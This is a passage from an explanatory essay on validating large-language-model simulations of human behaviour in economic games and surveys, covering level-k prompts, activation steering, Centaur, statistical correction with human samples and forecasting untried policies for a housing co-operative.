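as close as possible to the students' requests. The prompt for levels 1 to 3 received 47 per cent of the weight and one for levels 0 to 5 received 34 per cent. Most of the rest went to agents that pick lower numbers at random or take the safest option. A prompt that described the agent as *Homo economicus* received none.

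To measure the remaining error, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

sum over all requests x of P(x) × log[P(x) / Q(x)]

where P(x) is the share of people who request x and Q(x) the share of agents. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. The weights came from the first game in the table alone.

| Game | GPT-4o without instructions | Level-k agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 2.7 | 0.3 |
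| Every request below 20 pays a flat 17, plus any bonus | 0.93 | 0.15 |
| Asking for 20 also earns the bonus if the other player asks for 11 | 0.95 | 0.28 |

The second and third games matter because it is easy to fit one game well. Manning and Horton made another set of agents, each told always to pick one particular number. With the right weights, these agents matched the original data perfectly, but on the other two games they did worse than GPT-4o without instructions. Agents based on historical figures or Myers-Briggs personality types also failed on those two games.

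The researchers then invented four games with numbers from 1 to 10 or 1 to 7 and ran the agents on them before collecting answers from 955 people. The level-k agents had 53 to 73 per cent less error than plain GPT-4o. In two of the four games, they also predicted the new participants' answers better than the students' results from the corresponding original game did.

A larger experiment varied the range of numbers, the size of the bonus and the rules for earning points, which gave 883,320 possible games. Manning and Horton drew 1,500 at random and kept the old prompts and weights. After exclusions, 4,249 people had played 1,490 games, about three people per game. The table compares the probability that the level-k agents assigned to people's actual choices with those from four other predictions.

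| Other prediction | Probability from the level-k agents, as a multiple |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o without instructions | 1.54 |
| Cognitive hierarchy, a mathematical model related to level-k | 1.48 |
| Nash equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing strategy alone | 1.38 |
| Every permitted number equally likely | 1.22 |

The last row shows that the level-k agents beat blind guessing by only a modest margin. The other multiples are larger only because those predictions did worse than blind guessing. However, this measure heavily penalises confident mistakes. About 24 per cent of people chose the number to which the agents gave the highest probability, compared with about 9 per cent expected from a random guess. The comparison with cognitive hierarchy wasn't in the preregistered plan, and the cognitive hierarchy model used a single setting from earlier research.

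Because the games were a random sample, the average advantage should hold across the whole family of 883,320 games, but the sampling doesn't support extending it to a different setting, such as fines in a housing co-operative. Manning and Horton accept that any use in a new setting requires an "inductive leap". Their method lets a reader see the stated theory and judge whether it suits the new setting.

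The prompt still leaves part of the theory to GPT-4o. It sets the number of reasoning steps but not the starting point, which is what a level-0 player would choose. In many of the new games that choice isn't obvious, and Manning and Horton could find no mechanical rule for working it out. The comparison between theories was also easy, since Julius Caesar is not a serious rival to level-k reasoning. Choosing between two plausible theories would be harder if both fit the first game.

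The co-operative could write one prompt for residents who match what others pay, one for residents who always pay the same amount and one for residents who never pay. It could weight the three prompts to fit human results from one public goods game, then test those weights on another game with a different return. If the residents who always pay the same amount get most of the weight, the assumption that people's contributions depend on what others contribute is doubtful.

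### Traits inside the model

Control vectors, which made some models more or less generous, alter a model's internal activity, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. *Computational Basis of Large Language Models' Decision Making in Social Simulation* (Ma, 2026) also examines this activity, looking for the traits that drive an agent's choices in the dictator game. Ma extracts the change in internal activity that corresponds to a change in the agent's description, such as from "male" to "female". Altering that component of the activity while the model runs can substantially change how the characteristic relates to the agent's decision. Researchers can therefore adjust the influence of a fact in the persona, whereas a prompt can only state the fact.

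*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a direction for generosity in the dictator game and applies it to other games. In the trust game, applying the direction raised the share of money that the model invested from 16.4 to 43.2 per cent, and reversing it lowered the share to 2.8 per cent. Contributions to a public good also rose when the direction was applied and fell when it was reversed, so the direction represents something more general than how the model plays one game.

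*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) reports that increasing a model's generosity raised its gifts in a dictator game from $15 to $55 out of $100, but that reducing generosity worked less reliably. Strong changes can damage the simulation. In the paper, they sometimes made the model's choices contradict its stated reasoning, and occasionally made it switch between English and Chinese.

Fan and colleagues compared two ways of finding traits in Llama 3.3 70B. A probe learns to recognise a trait from labelled examples, such as safe and risky choices. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into many features, which people can then try to name, so it can reveal traits that nobody was looking for. Both methods often changed behaviour more effectively than a simple persona did, but their advantage shrank when the prompts included examples or asked for step-by-step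 reasoning.

These methods need access to the model's internal activity, which developers of the leading commercial models don't normally give. The name of a trait is also the researcher's interpretation. A direction called "generosity" may represent politeness or a wish to please as well, in which case changing it would alter those traits too.

Conditional contribution is especially hard to capture this way, because it is a relationship. Write a resident's payment as

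payment = a + s × (what the others paid on average)

A resident who pays 5 points whatever the others do has a = 5 and s = 0. If steering raises every payment to 9, the resident is more generous but no more responsive to the others. The assumption is about s, so the researcher would need to look for a steering direction that separates people who match others from people who ignore them, and then check what the resident pays after the others make low, medium and high contributions.

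### Whether the agents follow the sentence

The simplest way to introduce an assumption is to write it into the persona. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) used a four-player public goods game with the option to punish. They added one sentence to every participant's profile and compared each run with a matching run without it. The experiment covered four models, 26 wordings of each sentence and 268 matched comparisons. Without any added sentence, participants contributed something in 84.8 per cent of their decisions and punished 6.7 times per run.

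| What the sentence describes | Decisions to contribute, in percentage points | Average contribution, in credits | Punishments per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Putting in what one expects from the others | +12.0 | +0.98 | −3.6 |
| Disliking to end up with less than the others | +0.4 | +1.26 | +4.6 |
| Being willing to pay to make a point | −2.7 | +1.45 | +15.6 |
| Taking whatever earns the most credits | −78.6 | −7.61 | −4.9 |

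The instruction to earn the most credits worked under every wording. Half the wordings of the dislike of having less moved the frequency of contributions in the opposite direction from the prediction. The sentence about matching the others lost about two thirds of its effect when the researchers moved it from the end of the profile to near the beginning.

The 12-point rise doesn't establish that participants matched one another. A player who gives what it expects the others to give will give a lot if it expects a lot, so the result also depends on an expectation that nobody wrote down.

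In another experiment by Liu and colleagues, sixteen participants played in changing groups, and some received a sentence about waiting for most of the others to contribute first. Taken literally, that means giving nothing in the first round, because nobody has contributed yet. Participants who received the sentence gave an average of 5.6 credits in that round, compared with 5.7 without it. A different sentence, about doing what the people around them were doing, raised first-round contributions to 7.3 credits, even though no one had yet seen what the others did. This second sentence seems to have acted as a general encouragement to give.

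The same words can also affect agents differently. In a simulated American neighbourhood, Liu and colleagues told every household that it preferred to live where most neighbours were its own kind. The neighbourhood was 30 per cent Black at the start, so this instruction gave Black households more reason to leave. But the share leaving per period rose from 5.8 to 8.7 per cent among white households, and only from 3.4 to 3.8 per cent among Black households. Something besides the instruction evidently influenced the models, perhaps accounts of white flight in American cities.

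A written assumption is still a hypothesis about the agents, so researchers have to run the test with contributions of 4, 10 and 16 points after writing it down.

### When the result is circular

If the agents follow the sentence, their matching is not a discovery, just as confirmation bias is not a discovery in agents told to show it. PIMMUR's rule against steering prompts is meant to catch such results.

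Schelling wrote his rule by hand, but the separation on his board was still a finding because the rule required much less separation than the board produced. A result can count as a finding if it could have come out differently with the assumption in place. Suppose four residents share a fund. Three of them each pay the average of what the other three residents paid last month, and the fourth never pays. If the three start at 10 points, they pay 6.7 the next month, then 4.4, then 3.0. No resident's rule mentions a collapse, but the fund collapses because of the rule and the mix of residents, and a different mix would have kept it going.

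The sentence about paying to make a point is a similar example. The finding that agents punished more often was close to circular, but it was an open question whether the extra punishment would sustain cooperation. The results were mixed, since participants contributed slightly less often but gave more on average.

Such a finding has the form "if people behave like this, then the fund will shrink", and the evidence that they do behave like this has to come from real people. A language model adds little when simple arithmetic gives the answer, as it does for the four residents. It becomes more useful when the residents also talk, make excuses or promise to pay next month.

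The reasoning can become circular again if the co-operative tries several sentences and keeps the one that reproduces last year's payments into the repair fund. It can then test that sentence only against payments it didn't use to choose it, such as next year's.

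## What a successful test allows one to conclude

Suppose the simulated residents pass that last test and predict the next year's payments into the repair fund well. The co-operative now wants to know what fines would do, and it has no record of payments under fines. Its reasoning is that the simulation matched people there, so it can rely on the simulation here. Written out, that argument has four premises:

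1. In the tested setting, simulated behaviour matched human behaviour within the tolerance.
2. It matched because the model responds to such situations as people do, and not because of recall, tuning or luck.
3. The behaviour that matched is the behaviour the new conclusion is about.
4. The new setting does not differ from the tested one in any way that would break the match.

Human data can settle the first premise, and experiments that the model cannot have read about support the second. The third is easy to overlook. The co-operative wants to know how much payments will change but tested only their level, and agents can get the level right while overreacting to every treatment. The fourth is the hardest to support because nobody has human results from the new setting. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) distinguishes studies that replicate known effects from those that simulate new phenomena,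 often without any human baseline. A researcher who cites successful replications to support a simulation of something new is relying on the fourth premise.

### The case for trusting a match

Newer models have predicted human results much better than older ones. In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) cite the 70 survey experiments that Ashokkumar and colleagues collected. The correlation between predicted and real effects, adjusted for measurement error, was −0.09 and 0.25 for two versions of GPT-3, 0.82 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, compared with 0.84 for lay forecasters.

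Anthis and colleagues see five remaining problems: too little diversity, bias about particular groups, answers shaped to please the user, human-looking answers produced by non-human mechanisms, and poor generalization to new settings. They consider all five tractable, partly because most studies have used only a few of the known remedies. Some object that a model can only fill gaps between cases it has seen. Anthis and colleagues reply that as training data grow to include, for example, the purchase records of the largest companies, those gaps may come to cover much of the behaviour that social scientists want to explain. For instance, few co-operatives have fined their members for late repair payments, but many organizations have fined people for other reasons.

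Their recommendations are more cautious than their title. They support pilot and exploratory studies now, and wider use in a domain only after simulations have predicted new human data there. They want researchers to publish the predictions before collecting those data, alongside forecasts by human experts. They also point out that nobody reported how well GPT-4 did, in the 70 experiments, on the effects that people found hard to predict, which are the ones a scientist would most like to discover.

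According to Hullman and colleagues, Kozlowski and Evans suggest that a match with human data in one context may justify simulations where such data are difficult or impossible to collect. But in *Simulating Subjects* (2025), Kozlowski and Evans list six weaknesses of current models, including their lack of a body and of a sense of time, and write that validation against human data "remains essential".

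Centaur is an ambitious attempt to build a model that generalizes. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, created it by further training Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, on 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychological experiments. They say it can predict and simulate behaviour in "any experiment expressible in natural language", and they tested it on data increasingly unlike its training data.

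They measured how well a model predicts by averaging −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the choice a person made. An average of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.44), or 64 per cent. The table converts all their results this way.

| What was new to Centaur | Centaur | Llama 3.1 70B | Specialized psychological models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The participants | 64% | 56% | 57% |
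| The story (magic carpets in place of spaceships) | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| The structure (three options in place of two) | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| The whole domain (logical reasoning) | 19% | 15% | Not tested |

The rows are hard to compare because the number of possible answers differs, but Centaur beat its rivals in each. This is evidence for the fourth premise, at least for individual tasks in a laboratory. The advantage seems to shrink as tasks become less like those in training. *Cross-Centaur* (2026), which trains a successor to carry information about a person from one task to another, reports smaller gains on types of task absent from training, and a similar gap for Centaur.

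### Predicting a choice and producing behaviour

All the figures in that table come from predicting a person's next choice when the model can see the person's earlier ones. An agent in a simulated society has no human record to predict from, because its history consists of its own earlier actions.

A rule can predict a player's next choice well and still simulate the player badly. Suppose a player chooses between two slot machines for 100 rounds. The first machine pays out more often until round 50, when the two swap payout rates. The player notices after a few rounds and switches from the first machine to the second in round 55. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the player's last 99 choices. But a simulation that uses this rule and starts with the first machine never switches.

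Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, ran Centaur on a task of this kind. Centaur predicted choices better than Llama, but when it had to play all the rounds itself, it adapted less clearly than Llama, and in some runs it never adapted. The reference choices came from a standard learning model rather than people. The second task used human data. People explore unfamiliar options more when they have six choices left than when they have one, but Centaur's own play did not show this difference. On a card-sorting test absent from Centaur's training, a specialized model was better than Centaur at both predicting and producing choices.

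Binz and colleagues had reported success on the second of these tasks. In their simulation, Centaur earned 54.1 points on average and people earned 52.8, with a similar amount of deliberate exploration. However, they measured total reward and an exploration parameter, while Namazova and colleagues tracked the share of best choices from one trial to the next. Two players can earn the same total through quite different sequences of choices, and the sequence matters in a simulation of many rounds. The co-operative's agents may predict each month's payment well from the real record of the month before, yet still go wrong when they have to generate a whole year.

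Other critics object to the claim that Centaur is a general model of the mind. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) argues that Centaur always performs the same task, continuing a story about someone in an experiment, and that only the stories change. It grants that Centaur may do this well. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether matching human behaviour shows that the underlying mechanisms match too.

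Mechanisms bear on the fourth premise, because a match that a model reaches by a different mechanism from people's may not hold when the situation changes. A forecaster might still not care about the mechanism. As Namazova and colleagues note, AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold.

### Small errors in the wrong places

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, prove that a researcher can safely substitute a model's answers for human ones without correction, whatever the question, only if two conditions hold. The training data must not overlap with the researcher's material in a way that affects the results, and the model must reproduce the human answers without error. They treat the model as a black box, so the result doesn't depend on how it works.

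The second condition sounds absurdly strict, but small errors can do a lot of damage if they vary with the treatment. In this invented example, payments are out of 20 points:

| | People | Agents | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without fines | 10 | 9 | −1 |
| With fines | 12 | 13 | +1 |
| Effect of fines | 2 | 4 | +2 |

The agents are never off by more than a point, and their errors average zero, yet the estimated effect is twice the true one. If the errors had the opposite signs, the estimate would be zero. In general, the estimated effect is off by the difference between the average errors in the two conditions. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration by Egami and colleagues in which a model labelled 90 per cent of cases correctly, but a regression on those labels was biased by about 30 per cent, and its 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 per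 cent of the time.

The theorem concerns a model that researchers could use for any question without checking it. A researcher with one question only needs to know how far the agents' average in each condition can be from the human average. If the difference is at most δ, the estimated effect is off by at most 2δ. If δ is 1 point, a simulated rise of 4 points implies a real rise of between 2 and 6 points, so the co-operative could conclude that fines help. But to find δ, somebody has to compare the agents with people who face fines, and the co-operative has only tested the agents in the old setting.

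Researchers routinely extend results to untested settings. Someone who applies an experiment on students to a housing co-operative assumes that nothing important differs between the two. Hullman and colleagues therefore go a little too far in concluding that a researcher who could be confident of meeting the second condition would no longer need the simulation. But the assumption that nothing important differs is easier to defend between groups of people, because we know from long experience how people resemble and differ from each other. With language models, that experience can mislead. Writing the persona as a bulleted list made GPT-5.2's agents cooperate 75 percentage points less, which nobody would expect from experience with people. Ludwig and colleagues warn against judging models by analogy with people, since a model may do well on one task and badly on another that looks almost the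 same to us.

How much the new setting differs from the one tested therefore matters a great deal. In a blog post, Jessica Hullman is more hopeful about filling in missing survey answers, where the model has related answers to work from, than about extrapolating to new scenarios. For new scenarios, she thinks researchers are left with rules of thumb.

### Letting simulations choose and people decide

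Some researchers avoid relying on the fourth premise by using the simulation only to decide what to test on people. In a demanding test of this approach, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, 2026) had a program search for psychological theories with Centaur as the only participant.

The task was to choose between two products using up to five numerical ratings, some more reliable than others. The program began with two well-known theories. In one, people choose using only the most reliable rating on which the products differ. In the other, they choose the product that is better on more of the ratings. Language-model agents designed experiments to distinguish the competing theories, Centaur supplied the choices, and the program rewrote the weaker theory. After 25 cycles, Jagadish and colleagues compared the final theories with ten experiments on people.

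| Theory | Typical error in predicting the share of people who choose a product |
| --- | --- |
| Most reliable rating only | 33 percentage points |
| Count of ratings won | 40 |
| Two final theories found with Centaur | 14 and 18 |
| Two theories found with people | 13 and 13 |

The theories found with people had an advantage, because the program had derived them from these same ten experiments. In the best theory found with Centaur, a person goes through the ratings in order of reliability, stops if one difference stands out, and otherwise weighs them all together.

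Jagadish and colleagues explain that a simulation can be less accurate when it is used to choose between theories than when it is used to estimate a quantity. Suppose one theory predicts that 80 per cent of people will choose the first product and another predicts 30 per cent, while the true figure is 70. A simulation that gives 60 per cent is off by 10 points but still favours the better theory. If the theories predicted 70 and 62 per cent, the same simulation would favour the wrong one. They therefore recommend switching to human participants once the theories make similar predictions, or once the experiments differ greatly from the model's training data.

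The experiments stayed close to Centaur's training data, which included a version of the task with yes-or-no ratings. Participants did not interact, and the program ran only once. The two starting theories were also easy to beat, since both ignore how large a difference is. Still, the theories that a simulation had produced held up in a final test on people.

The co-operative could do the same. Fines may work because residents fear them, or because residents expect their neighbours to pay once everyone faces a fine. If the first theory is right, a fine that only one resident knows about should affect that resident as much as a public fine would. A simulation could help find the situation where the two theories' predictions differ most, and the co-operative could then run a small experiment with real residents to decide between them.

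Screening a long list of ideas is less certain to be useful. Suppose 10 of 200 possible treatments work on people. A simulation that flags 80 per cent of the treatments that work and 40 per cent of those that don't will flag 8 that work and 76 that don't. About 10 per cent of the flagged treatments work, compared with 5 per cent of the full list, so the researcher needs only about half as many human experiments for each discovery. If false alarms were as frequent as Cui and colleagues found, screening would save almost no experiments. Small effects are especially difficult to predict. Hullman and colleagues cite a set of simulations that got the direction right for 10 of 12 effects, and both failures were among the smaller effects.

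Researchers who test only the treatments the simulation recommends will not find the two that work but were never flagged. They also won't learn what the simulation systematically misses, and they may believe they have searched far more widely than they have. Testing a small random sample of the rejected treatments on people would let them estimate how many effective ones the screening misses.

### Correcting a simulation with human answers

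Researchers who can ask a sample of people the actual question have a stronger option, statistical correction, which uses the human answers to estimate the simulation's error and remove it.

Suppose a national federation wants to know what share of its members would accept fines. A researcher simulates 10,000 members, and 62 per cent of them accept. The researcher also draws 400 other members at random, asks them the question and simulates each of them with the same model and prompt. Of the 400 people, 50 per cent accept, while 60 per cent of their simulated counterparts do. The correction takes three steps:

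1. Start with the large simulated sample: 0.62.
2. Estimate the simulation's error from the matched cases: 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10.
3. Subtract the error: 0.62 − 0.10 = 0.52.

The result is higher than the 0.50 that the 400 people gave because the correction allows for those people being, according to the simulation, slightly less favourable to fines than members in general (0.60 against 0.62). Without the correction, the 10,000 simulated answers would have produced an estimate of 0.62 with a margin of error of only about 0.01. On this evidence, that estimate would have been quite wrong.

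If the simulation predicts individuals badly, the difference between 0.60 and 0.62 is mostly noise, and the researcher should give it less weight. Hullman and colleagues describe a version with an adjustable weight λ:

corrected estimate = H − λ × (S₄₀₀ − S₁₀₀₀₀)

Here H is the human average, and the two S terms are the simulated averages for the 400 and the 10,000. A weight of 1 gives 0.52, and a weight of 0 gives the human average of 0.50. With the best weight, the variance of the estimate is

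(σ² / n) × [1 − ρ² × N / (N + n)]

where σ² is the variance of the human answers, n the number of people, N the number of additional simulated answers, and ρ the correlation between people's answers and those of their simulated counterparts. The first factor, σ²/n, is the variance of the human average alone, so the bracket shows how much the simulation helps. In the example, N / (N + n) is 10,000 / 10,400, or 0.9615. If ρ is 0.5, the bracket is 1 − 0.25 × 0.9615 = 0.7596. The 400 people are then worth as much as 400 / 0.7596, or about 527 people without a simulation.

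| Correlation ρ | What the 400 people are worth |
| --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 416 |
| 0.3 | 438 |
| 0.5 | 527 |
| 0.7 | 756 |
| 0.9 | 1,809 |

Adding more agents would hardly help. With a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number would make the 400 people only as informative as 533. The choice of weight matters more. If agents and people vary by the same amount, keeping the weight at 1 with a correlation of 0.3 would make the 400 people only as informative as about 278, so the simulation would make the estimate worse.

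The correlations in the lower rows are far above those researchers have measured for individuals, which averaged about 0.20 in the 19 studies of digital twins. Actual gains have therefore been modest. Hullman and colleagues describe a project that added 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas, which raised the effective size of the human sample to at most 11,275. Better models should raise these figures, but people's own inconsistency limits how high they can go.

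Correction works better for labelling text, where careful readers mostly agree. Ludwig and colleagues took samples of 5,000 descriptions of bills in the US Congress and used human labels for 250 descriptions in each sample. The corrected estimates had almost no bias, whichever model and prompt the researchers used, and were more precise than estimates from the 250 human labels alone.

The method does not assume that the simulation is accurate. It does assume several other things:

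- The people and the additional simulated members come from the same population, or the researcher knows how to reweight them. If only keen members reply to the survey, the correction removes the error for keen members.
- The human answers played no part in training the model or choosing the prompt. Otherwise the error will look smaller among the matched cases than it is elsewhere.
- The human sample is large enough to estimate the error reliably. An unlucky sample can still produce a poor estimate.
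- The observations are independent of one another.

Statistical correction also requires that people have answered the question the researcher wants to settle. A researcher who finds an error of 10 points on fines cannot infer the error on a levy for solar panels. Correction makes the fourth premise unnecessary because it uses human data from the new setting, so it cannot help where no such data exist. Hullman and colleagues add that a researcher with enough human answers to estimate the error may find that those answers already answer the question.

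### When the observation is a whole group

In a simulated society, the outcome of interest is usually something a group does, such as whether contributions collapse. The people in a group influence one another, so the group counts as one observation. Four hundred people playing in groups of four provide 100 observations, but 400 people living in one town provide only one if the question is how the town behaves.

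The formula still applies if n and N count groups. With 100 human groups, 2,500 simulated ones and a correlation of 0.5, the estimate is about as precise as one from 132 human groups alone. But a correlation that high may be unattainable. In Granovetter's crowd, one person's threshold decided whether a riot took place, and a simulated crowd would have to get such details right to match the human crowd's behaviour. With only a few human groups, a researcher can't estimate the correlation.

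Experiments on large groups are rarer still. Kwok (2025), in an article for Stanford's business school, describes one that researchers ran with 61 million Facebook users on the day of the 2010 midterm elections in the United States. Some users saw a reminder to vote, and others saw the same reminder with the faces of friends who had already voted. The researchers assigned users at random, so they could compare the two messages. They would need other networks and elections to learn how much the result depended on those they studied. Sadegh Shirani, who works on simulated networks of 20,000 users, told Kwok that "the 2010 election happens only once."

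Correcting individual answers doesn't solve the problem, because the correction adjusts an average after the simulation has finished. If agents contribute too much in the first round, the researcher can subtract the excess from that round's average, but the agents have already responded to the inflated contributions in the second round. To prevent this, the researcher would have to correct how each agent responds during the simulation, and even a small remaining error could grow over ten rounds.

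The co-operative could use statistical correction for a survey on fines or an experiment with a hundred small groups, but it has no data with which to correct a simulation of how its one community would develop over five years.

### Policies that nobody has tried

A simulation of a new policy cannot be compared with human results until someone introduces the policy. As Lucas argued, a simulation's accuracy under the old rules is weak evidence that it will be accurate under the new ones, though other kinds of evidence are available.

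Anthis and colleagues suggest testing the components of a large simulation on people. The co-operative could run separate experiments on how residents react to their neighbours' payments, to being fined and to seeing someone else fined. If the simulation failed any of these tests, the co-operative would have good reason to distrust the forecast. It would still not know after a pass on all of them how the reactions combine, for example whether residents who resent a fine persuade others to stop paying.

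A record of forecasts for earlier policies would test the combination. Suppose a simulation has predicted the effects of 20 new policies before anyone knew the results, and its largest error was 3 percentage points. If the next policy is similar in kind, so that each of the 21 errors is equally likely to be the largest, the chance that the new error exceeds 3 points is 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent. A predicted rise of 8 points would then be good evidence that the policy helps. This calculation holds only if the new policy is similar in kind to the other 20. Researchers can meet that condition for games by drawing them at random from a defined family, as Manning and Horton did, but governments don't choose policies at random.

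Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, reports new work by the economist Eva Vivalt in which language models predicted the outcomes of preregistered economic trials, published in 2026, with surprising accuracy. Recht is otherwise sceptical of simulated participants and distinguishes prediction from measurement. An election forecast can succeed without anyone talking to a voter, and the vote count will show whether it was right, but there is no such count for checking a claim about what the public thinks. By the same reasoning, the co-operative's forecast of next year's payments is easier to trust than a simulated account of why residents will pay, because the forecast can be checked against the actual payments.

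Agreement between several models is weaker evidence than it seems. Ludwig and colleagues point out that models share much of their training data, so their errors tend to be correlated. Five models that all predict a rise therefore don't provide five independent pieces of evidence.

Some questions can never be checked, such as how people in the eighteenth century would have answered a modern survey. A researcher could define the object of study as a given model's answers, which would make the results correct by definition. Ludwig and colleagues observe that such results would be about the model, and that a new model might give different ones.

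Most policies can be tried on a small scale first, so the simulation's predictions can be checked. The federation could choose 40 of its co-operatives by lot, publish what the simulation predicts for them, then introduce fines in 20, also chosen by lot, and leave the other 20 as they are. Within a year it would have results from whole groups of people under the new rules and would know how far to trust the simulation's forecast for its other co-operatives.
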